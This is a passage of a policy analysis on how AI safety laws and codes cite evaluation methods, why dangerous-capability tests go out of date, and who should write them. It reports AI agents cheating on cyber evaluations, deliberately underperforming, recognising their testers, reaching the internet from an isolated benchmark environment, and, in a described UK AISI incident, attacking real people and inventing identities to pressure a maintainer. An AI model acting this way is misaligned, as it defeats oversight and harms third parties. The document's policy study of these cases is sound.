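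SB 53 does not define the three kinds of document, and institutes' guidance fits none of them well. NIST AI 800-2 is draft guidance, not a formal national standard. No standards body backs the Network's July document, and because governments wrote it, "industry-consensus" does not obviously describe it either. A developer may still cite both, because the list sets only the minimum that the framework must discuss.

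The duty to explain becomes stricter once a developer has written its framework, because the developer must then comply with it. Citing an institute's method precisely therefore carries more legal risk than referring vaguely to standards. Suppose one company writes, "We make ten attempts at every server, as the second edition of the *Cyber Test Procedure* requires," and another writes, "We consider relevant standards where appropriate." If both make three attempts, the first has broken its own framework and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The second has probably complied, unless it considered no standards at all, in which case its statement might be misleading.

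The first company could also amend its framework to allow three attempts. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public would at least learn that the company had abandoned the institute's method.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to the committee's analysis. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, and must summarise in its report on each new model how far they were involved. Neither duty sets a minimum amount of outside testing. Whistleblowers may therefore be important, since a company's own staff are most likely to know how many attempts it really made.

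SB 53 also contains a true safe harbour, but only for reporting serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document, and the state treats it as compliant to the extent that it follows the document. A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the document's requirements violates California law, even if the document is only guidance at the federal level.

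The same section addresses one of the main dangers of a dynamic reference, that an agency may later weaken the cited document. If the federal document no longer meets the conditions, the state must revoke the designation. A legislature could use this design for evaluations by letting a regulator designate the *Cyber Test Procedure* only if it was at least as strict as a minimum set in law, and requiring the regulator to revoke the designation if a later edition fell short. It would be hard, though, to write a minimum for hacking tests that was as easy to check as a reporting deadline.

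New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's text. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks that the two laws require as identical, but the wording differs slightly. The current text of section 1421, published by the New York State Senate as *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles incorporating standards. New York could use those two words against a company whose framework said only that it considers relevant standards "where appropriate".

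New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of RAISE. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, praised that version, which would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Because "reasonable" is an open clause, a court could have treated an institute's published method as evidence of what a reasonable company would do. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amending bill, repealed that text and replaced it with one close to California's, so an institute's method now matters mainly if a developer chooses to mention it.

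The amended act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, including additional requirements for reporting or publication. The office could probably require every developer to state how many attempts it made and whose procedure it followed. It is less clear whether the office could require ten attempts, because the act regulates what developers disclose and whether they keep to their own frameworks. New York's incident-reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), includes a safe harbour like California's, but developers that use it must also send the state copies of their federal reports.

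Large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the state opened its registration portal in November and that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James had set up an enforcement team. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

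Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal law should go further and let agencies start formal standard-setting processes, and then hold companies to the resulting standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more sympathetic to California's approach. It argues that rules made too early could entrench ineffective policies, so governments should first require companies to disclose evidence about risks and develop ways to verify it. This argument is stronger for disputed test methods than for basic facts such as the number of attempts. A state could require companies to disclose those facts in a standard form without prescribing a test method.

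Congress may override the state laws before courts have interpreted them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would also override state laws, create a federal duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The duty of care would be another open clause, and courts might use institutes' guidance to decide what care a developer should have taken.

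### South Korea and the Hiroshima code

Ko, Mok and Kim note in *Global AI governance law and policy* that South Korea's AI Basic Act delegates many of the technical details to decrees. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations may have to implement a risk management plan and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) by the law firm Cooley. When the act took effect, Cooley still expected more details in later regulations and guidelines.

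This is closest to official endorsement in the invented clause. If the ministry required ten attempts per server, it could probably change the number later without asking parliament to amend the act. Providers would get a clear rule, but they would have to wait for the ministry to write it.

The act also gives South Korea's AI safety institute a legal basis. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, Article 12 covers the institute and Article 14 covers the standardisation of AI technology. South Korea could therefore turn one of the institute's methods into a binding rule without an international vote. Foreign developers that serve Korean users might then have to follow a procedure that no other country had adopted.

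South Korea's safety duties for the most advanced models are a world first only in a narrow sense, although officials described them that way (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and SB 53 took effect three weeks before the Korean act. ICTbusiness' *South Korea Sets AI Safety Rules* also reported a phase-in of at least one year with an emphasis on consultation, so providers may have had little experience of enforcement so far.

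The G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct in October 2023. Its 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI include testing models inside and outside the organisation before release, and advancing international technical standards and adopting them where appropriate. Each organisation decides what is appropriate, and the code carries no penalties.

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting scheme for the code. Participating organisations answer a common set of questions about subjects such as risk evaluation, security and governance, and the OECD publishes their answers. It published the first reports, from about 20 organisations, that April. The scheme resembles SB 53's duty to explain, but no attorney general enforces it. A company could describe three attempts as thorough testing, and the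 main consequence would be criticism from informed readers. The common questions make it easier to compare companies' descriptions, but not their scores.

### What companies' frameworks cite

Several leading companies published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, and these tended to cite outside documents more precisely for security than for evaluation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 listed RAND's report on securing model weights, ISO/IEC 42001 and a NIST catalogue of security controls among the guidance it would draw on to protect its models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 tied its recommended security levels to RAND's scale. Companies could cite established security standards, but the Network had not yet finished its first guidance on evaluation.

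xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 was more specific about tests. It named several public benchmarks, including MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, and set a limit of less than 50% for dishonest answers. A precise limit lets outsiders check the company's promise, but the company chose both the benchmark and the number. These three documents are a small sample, and companies revise their frameworks often, so newer versions may rely more on institutes' work.

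METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests how a company might respond to the clause on national and international standards in California's SB 53. The template, which companies can copy freely, states an aim to meet or exceed the requirements of both the EU code and SB 53, and a footnote to that statement quotes the clause. A company that adopted this wording would in effect be citing the EU code as an outside standard or best practice. That would direct a reader in California to the code's "state of the art" requirement, which does not specify how many attempts the company must make.

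METR cautions that the template is not state-of-the-art and doesn't represent its own recommendations. An August 2025 version included a measurable risk tier for cyber attacks as an example. A model reaches that tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This threshold is a time horizon, so a company that copied it would still have to choose the tasks and decide how to elicit the model's abilities.

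The template also tells companies to use information from the "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" when they look for new risks. METR last updated the template on 18 November 2025, less than a month before the Network dropped that name.

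## Why cited methods go out of date, and how they are renewed

METR's August 2025 template set its example tier for cyber attacks at challenges that take a human expert eight hours. At the start of 2026, the best model METR had measured succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a human about five hours. By March, the estimate for Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, as Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Software tasks are not cyber challenges, so this doesn't show that any model had reached the tier. But a company that adopted the template in August would have had good reason to reconsider the tier within seven months.

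A test that was sound when a code cited it may become unsound for several reasons, such as models becoming more capable, and the fix depends on the reason. Harder tasks won't help if models were trained on the answers, and new questions won't help if a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

### Tasks that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to its maximum, as they did on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's 2026 report on GLM-5.2. METR's time-horizon suite shows that a test becomes imprecise well before every model passes it. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of an earlier model, Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few very long tasks, and its staff had often estimated how long a person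 would need for them instead of timing someone. If a code had set a tier at 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it.

Near saturation, the choice of analysis also matters more, and two careful analysts could put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. A 20% cut would lower a nine-hour estimate to just over seven hours, which would move the model below an eight-hour tier. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the horizons by 28–47%.

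### Leaked answers

A model that learned a test's answers in training scores higher without being more capable. Suppose a model would break into 33% of the 100 practice servers unaided. If the solutions to 20 of them leak into its training data, it breaks into those 20 and about 26 of the other 80, which raises its score to 46%.

Overstating an older model's dangerous ability can reduce testing of a newer one under the EU code, because a new model that scores no higher than an older one may not need external evaluation. For example, if the older model scored 46% with leaked answers and a more capable new model scores 40% without them, the new model looks weaker.

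Leaks of this kind are hard to prove because developers seldom publish their training data. For example, a leak is only one possible explanation for the gap between GLM-5.2's results on public and unpublished software benchmarks.

Agents can also look for answers while a test is running. In a case that OpenAI disclosed on 27 July 2026, its models found a way from an isolated research environment to the internet during a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym (Paubox, 2026). They identified Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, as a likely source of information about the benchmark. Keeping the answers out of the training data would not have prevented this.

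The EU code has some protection against tests leaking into training data. Its glossary suggests that companies respect "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that a benchmark's makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. Signatories also promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission.

### Better elicitation and cheating

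A score can go out of date even if neither the model nor the test changes. In the Network's July 2025 exercise on agents, doubling a limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. A year later, UK AISI reported that raising the cap on computing power changed the measured ability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A code could have fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens in 2025 on good evidence, but by 2026 that limit might have hidden much of what a new model could do.

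Models also exploit the scoring. On 21 July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose software records that a model broke into 60 of the 100 practice servers, but a tester reads the transcripts and finds that the model copied a published solution in 12 cases. Without those 12, the score is 48%, below the company's 50% tier.

Some of what a tester might call cheating demonstrates the ability being tested. A model that gets into a server by a route the test's designers overlooked has still broken in, and a criminal could use that ability. The method therefore needs a rule for deciding which unintended successes count, and a method written before models behaved this way may not have one.

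### Models that recognise a test

In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model that has identified its host as a testing institute can easily infer that it is being tested. The experiment examined what an agent can find out, so it is not evidence that the agent would then behave differently.

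If a model that could break into 60 of 100 servers deliberately fails on 20 of those 60, it scores 40% instead of 60%. Making ten attempts at each server wouldn't correct this, because the model can hold back every time. A larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong score.

Appendix 3 of the EU code requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. It gives examples, such as fine-tuning and changes to the prompt or tools, but does not specify how to tell whether a model is sandbagging. In December 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of ten detection methods. Whichever method a company chooses, it will have to check that the method still works on each new model, since a more capable model may be better at hiding what it can do.

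### Dangers outside the test

A cited method can still work as designed but miss new risks. Question sets, for example, don't measure what an agent does with tools and internet access, and tests before release come too late to prevent harm that a model causes inside the company that built it.

In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports a possible twofold speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

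The Code partly covers internal use. Its definition of "use" includes use by the company itself, and a Model Report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. However, a company doesn't have to complete its first full assessment of a model until it is ready to put the model on the market, and lighter tests are enough before then. A company could therefore use a powerful model in its own research for months before anyone tested it to the standard the Code requires for release.

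### How fast a test wears out

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's finding that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for m months:

growth in time horizon = 2^(m / 3.6)

Suppose a code or standard cites a test whose tasks are all equally long, and the best model succeeds at 10% of them on the day someone proposes it. In the time-horizon curve given earlier, with b set to 1, the odds of success are proportional to the horizon. The last column below shows the best model's score on this test at the end of each renewal period.

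| Renewal period | Months | Growth in time horizon | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report update under the Code | 6 | about 3-fold | 26% |
| Framework assessment under the Code | 12 | about 10-fold | 53% |
| Review of the Code that its chairs suggested | 24 | about 100-fold | 92% |
| Typical ISO standard | 36 | about 1,000-fold | 99% |

If a committee chose a hard test at the start of a three-year process, the leading models would nearly always pass it by the time the standard was published. The best model's score would rise from 10% to 90% in about 23 months. Real benchmarks last longer because their tasks vary in length, but a steeper curve would make them go out of date sooner.

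The estimates for short periods are much more reliable than those for long ones. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A 10% error would put growth over three years between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold, but growth over six months would only range from 2.9-fold to 3.6-fold.

Nobody can test the three-year figure yet, either. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. A 1,000-fold increase would bring that to about 14 working years, and no evaluator can time people on tasks that long.

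### Longer tasks and greater risk

A 1,000-fold increase in time horizon would not make a model 1,000 times as dangerous. Suppose the attack on a hospital would take a skilled person 20 hours. With the same simple curve, these are a model's chances of completing it:

| Time horizon | Chance of completing a 20-hour attack |
|---|---|
| 2.7 hours | 12% |
| 27 hours | 57% |
| 270 hours | 93% |
| 2,700 hours | 99% |

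The first tenfold increase multiplies the chance of success by almost five, while the last adds only 6 percentage points. Longer horizons might also enable attacks that nobody could attempt before, and the risk would then grow faster than in the table. The harm also depends on factors that a time horizon doesn't measure, such as the hospital's defences, the model's safeguards and the number of criminals with access to the model.

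A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a company spaced its risk tiers at equal multiples of task length, the tiers would not be equally spaced in difficulty.

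Most of METR's tasks are also ones that software can mark. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reported that newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. For now, people still have to write replacements for outdated tests.

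In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap equals about a year and a half of growth at METR's rate. Naam concludes that forecasts based on time-horizon charts are far too high. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of what a model can do in an office, but a weaker reason to keep an old test, because models can saturate a benchmark whether or not they are useful at work.

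### What the Code makes companies renew

The Code requires each Signatory to keep two documents up to date. The Framework describes how the company manages severe risks in general, and the Model Report applies this to a particular model.

Under Measure 1.3, a company must assess its Framework every 12 months, starting when it puts a model on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. Such reasons could include a serious incident with a similar model or a change in what the company's own models can do. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Given METR's trend, the company should therefore ask whether its tests would still work on a model with ten times the horizon.

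A company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. If its next tier is at 80 hours and its best model is at 27, it would reach that tier in about five and a half months at METR's rate. A company that made this estimate only once a year could easily reach the tier before its next estimate.

Model Reports are updated more often. Under Measure 7.6, a company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

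A company must also update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The examples in Measure 7.6 include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". A company may therefore have to reopen a finished assessment because of an institute's research. If an institute showed that three attempts per server were too few, the company that had scored 39% would have to consider whether its case for releasing the model still held. If the case no longer held, the company would have to redo the parts of the assessment that were no longer sound.

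The rule lets the company make the first judgement about whether an improvement is material. It also sets no fixed deadline for the update, which the company must finish "within a reasonable amount of time". But if the company itself changes the model, it must complete the assessment before it makes the change available.

The Code also deals with comparisons that go out of date. If a model used as a safe reference loses that status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it had skipped. On METR's trend, time horizons would triple in that time.

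### Updating the Code itself

Companies can update their own documents but not the text of the Code, parts of which are already going out of date. Measure 2.1 still refers to the Network by its old name. More seriously, the Code defines outside attackers as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. As AI agents do more of an attacker's work, the same budget will buy a more dangerous attack, but the definition stays the same.

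The Code's chairs foresaw this problem and asked the Commission to present an update mechanism together with the Code, in a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. The reviews would involve independent experts and other interested groups, but could be less thorough than the nine months of drafting. Emergency updates could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

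They also recommended a foresight unit inside the AI Office, because they had found that nobody there was responsible for following developments in the most advanced AI. Without such a unit, an emergency procedure might not be much use, since someone has to notice that a method has failed before anyone can replace it.

It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted any of this. In September 2026, its page on the Code mentioned the Signatories' taskforce but no update mechanism or review under way. If the Commission followed the two-year suggestion, the first review would be due in July 2027. The AI Office can issue guidance before then, which would probably be the quickest way to tell companies that a common test no longer works.

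### Keeping a citation current

The Code guards against going out of date mainly by describing the properties of a good test in Appendix 3 without naming a particular one. Its requirement for internal validity covered the ten-attempt finding before anyone made it, and will cover whatever replaces the practice servers. Like any open clause, this creates legal uncertainty. And if every company picks its own test and changes it each year, the AI Office can't easily tell whether models in general have become more dangerous.

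A versioned annex would give companies more certainty. The main text would keep the general requirements, and the annex would name specific tests and settings, which the AI Office could replace without reopening the rest. METR already versions its measurements similarly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the original version from March 2025 beside version 1.1, which uses a larger set of tasks.

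Updating a test through an annex would make new results harder to compare with old ones, as METR's change of version shows. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models with the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 changed from 109 days to 89. A 55% rise would take a model from a six-hour horizon to 9.3 hours, so it would pass an eight-hour tier because the test had changed. An annex would therefore need to specify which version decides whether a company has reached a tier. Testing the same models on both versions for a while would help, but it would roughly double the cost.

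An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to keep a cited test. If each citation lapsed after 12 months unless the AI Office renewed it, no test could stay in force just because everyone forgot about it. But a small office might miss the date, leaving companies with no named method to follow. The safest fallback would be the general requirements of Appendix 3. A citation could instead lapse when the best model scored 90% on the test, which would tie expiry to the rising scores that cause saturation. But developers would have some influence over the date, because they decide which scores to publish.

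Private test sets mainly protect against leaked answers. They become too easy as fast as public ones do, and a model can recognise a secret test as well as a published one. Companies also reasonably object to rules whose content they cannot read. If an institute replaces the private questions every year, it has to keep some of the old ones to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or easier questions.

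An institute could also keep a public list of tests that it considers sound and remove any test as soon as it failed. This would be the fastest of these remedies, but the institute would need enough staff to keep the list current. METR warns that, because of its limited capacity, it may measure a new model some time after its release or skip it. A binding reference to such a list would be a dynamic reference, with the legal difficulties that brings in the EU. The AI Office could avoid most of these difficulties by treating the list as evidence of the state of the art, but companies would be less certain about what they must do.

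The most workable arrangement is probably for the Code to keep its general requirements and for the AI Office to publish an annex of example tests that expires after a year. A company could use a listed test with some confidence that the AI Office would accept it, or justify a different one. This would suit basic settings and lightweight benchmarks best, but tests of the most dangerous abilities may need changing faster than an annual list allows.

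### A method revised in nine weeks

UK AISI had to change one of its own methods in the summer of 2026. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, and had done 122 runs across seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs had acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

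The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

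UK AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, so they had not needed to break out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The institute had once judged open access an acceptable risk, and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

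Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Testers must now justify internet access each time. The revision took about nine weeks, during which time horizons would have grown by roughly half on METR's trend.

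The institute also based a new test on the incident. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out broadly similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

UK AISI could move this quickly because it owned the method and could change it without a vote. A company that had promised in its Framework to follow the July procedure exactly would have had to give its agents open internet access until it amended the Framework. For evaluations like this one, citing the current version would have been safer than citing a fixed edition.

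The revision may also make the test less realistic. The criminals in the hospital example can use the whole internet, and Appendix 3 requires a company to match their ability to get results out of a model. Tighter controls might lower a model's score, so results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. UK AISI says it aims to keep the test realistic, for example through fine-grained controls on what an agent can reach. To show that it had succeeded, it would have to run the same models under the new conditions and the old ones, and using the old ones would mean taking the original risk again.

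Developers may also change the conditions under which their models are tested. OpenAI announced that it would review its approach to third-party testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. If OpenAI became stricter than its competitors, UK AISI might have to test different companies' models under different conditions, and the models' scores would no longer be comparable.

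## Who decides what counts as good evaluation

OpenAI's review of third-party testing could limit which methods outsiders can use on its models. In the EU, the company first judges its own methods, the AI Office can dispute that judgement, and the courts can review the AI Office's decision. But the AI Office has few evaluators, so in a dispute over whether a test should allow three attempts or ten, it would probably rely on someone else's method. AI safety institutes, developers, standards bodies and independent evaluators all have some claim to write that method.

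### The case for each author

An institute can compare models from competing companies. A developer can seldom test a rival's unreleased model, so when two companies report different scores, neither can tell whether the models differ or only the test methods do. An institute with access to both models can give each one ten attempts at the same 100 servers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported that the US government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Institutes also have no models to sell, so they lose no customers when a model turns out to be dangerous. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that UK AISI was not created by either AI superpower, which could make it an honest broker on technical questions.

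Developers know their own models best. They can search the training data for leaked answers, test unfinished versions, and fine-tune a model to see what it does without its refusals. They also started early. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published an *Issue Brief* that set out to document its member firms' early best practices when there was little scientific consensus to draw on. The Network finished its own first guidance about two years later.

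But developers sell the models they test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, point out that companies use evaluations to market their models and to argue for or against regulation. Policymakers then treat these evaluations as standards, a word that suggests consensus and deliberation. Even at a company acting in good faith, staff who can defend giving a model either three attempts or ten have a commercial reason to choose three if that keeps the model below the company's risk tier. The EU code gives developers further influence by defining best practice as what providers accept.

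Formal standards bodies base their claim to decide what counts as good evaluation on their procedures. Their committees must consider objections from many countries, and no single government can withdraw an ISO standard after an election, whereas an institute can lose its budget, its name or its permission to publish. But the process is slow, and the standards bodies have not yet produced a full method for testing dangerous capabilities.

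Independent evaluators can check the institutes as well as the companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for outside auditors with deep access to companies' non-public information. Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain if audits were required. Brundage also heads AVERI, which launched in January 2026, the month the paper came out.

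Non-profits are writing shared methods too. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group that wants to make biological evaluations comparable across organisations and countries. It distinguishes what an evaluator tested from what the findings can establish. For example, testing only a model's answers does not measure how much the model helps a person in a laboratory.

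In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference alongside which the Network met in San Diego, lead the work of forming a consensus instead. Bommasani argues that researchers have ways to generate and summarise evidence but no established way to agree on what it shows. A conference could give the AI Office a broad view of the state of the art, although few participants can test unreleased models.

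### Access that others can withdraw

Unlike most other authors, the institutes have access to unreleased models, but UK AISI has it only as long as companies cooperate. This could change quickly, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked American developers to hold back new models from UK AISI. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quoted the explanation "because they're American companies". A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), added that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. That concern is reasonable if a new model can find flaws in software that government agencies use.

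The companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico. Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The first refusal may have had a different cause, so the White House's reversal may not have removed every obstacle. The reversal came on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described it as a softer American stance on international safety work.

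The interruption lasted 17 days, 12 of them business days. Under the EU code, evaluators need at least 20 business days in most cases. If a company had planned to give UK AISI those 20 days just before a release, the institute would have lost more than half of them.

Depending on a company's goodwill could also make an institute reluctant to criticise it. UK AISI's publications offer some evidence against this. The institute reported finding vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested, and it named the models responsible for the July incident. However, outsiders can't see what it decided not to publish.

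*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability from political theory. An overseer must be able to observe what the other party does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences. UK AISI can do the first two when a company cooperates, but it cannot impose a penalty. The AI Office has legal powers to do all three. An institute may therefore write good methods that it cannot enforce, while the AI Office, which has the power to enforce them, would struggle to write them alone.

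An institute's published methods would still be useful if it lost access. The AI Office could still cite a study that showed why three attempts are too few. But the institute would find it harder to revise the method for the newest models, where companies and regulators most need its help. It could keep working on open-weight models, though the best of these are months behind closed ones.

Independent evaluators have the same problem. METR could not have assessed AI research at Anthropic without the company's cooperation. The US government may also affect who can use a new model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a Next Web article that cites CNBC, reports that the lists of partners that get special access to certain Anthropic and OpenAI models now need government approval. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

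### A new name and an absent member

Governments can also change what their institutes work on and publish. Gizmodo reported that CAISI would probably continue to evaluate models internally but might not be able to share its findings with the public. An institute that can't publish its findings is much less useful to anyone writing a code, even if it keeps its experts and its access to models.

The Network's ten members have to reconcile different political aims. When they published their points of agreement in February 2026, NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, alongside good measurement science. The British announcement of the same work emphasised shared practice. The two announcements, the removal of "safety" from the Network's name and the American absence from the third joint exercise support two quite different accounts of what has happened.

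On the more pessimistic account, the members have weakened the Network's focus on safety. They created it to study the risks of advanced AI, but their first agreed guidance covers statistics and leaves out agents, tests of safeguards and human uplift studies, which matter most for severe harm. NAAIMES (2026), the July document published under the Network's initials, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to the "trusted adoption" of AI. The United States also missed the exercise on agents, the subject on which the Network most needs new guidance.

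The other account is that measurement is what the members can still agree on. A government that wants faster adoption and one that fears catastrophe both need to know whether a score of 60% is accurate. They can agree to keep tuning data separate from evaluation data without settling how dangerous AI is. The United States also took a larger role after missing the exercise. CAISI hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and its draft shaped the July guidance. Its absence may have had a practical cause, since the Commerce Secretary had announced the centre's reorganisation in June 2025, a month before the exercise.

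The second account fits the Network's output better. Its members have kept meeting, and their guidance is more detailed than February's eight points. But the first account is right about where the work on dangerous capabilities is happening. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities together, not as part of a ten-member exercise. If cyber methods develop mainly through such partnerships, the AI Office may have to enforce rules based on methods it did not help design.

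Politics can also influence a technically sound evaluation, because governments choose which models and risks to examine. Many of CAISI's published reports are on Chinese models, for example. That choice doesn't affect the statistical methods, so a company could safely borrow them, but it should not take the lack of a CAISI report on some other model as evidence that the model is safe.

### Metrics that nobody outside can read

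The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished a framework for evaluating advanced AI models. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). President Trump had ordered the work in an executive order of 2 June. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests that companies can choose to take before they release a model.

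The next day, officials told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish the framework, but said they planned a public event to promote it. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the reviews would cover only closed models. They would miss open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

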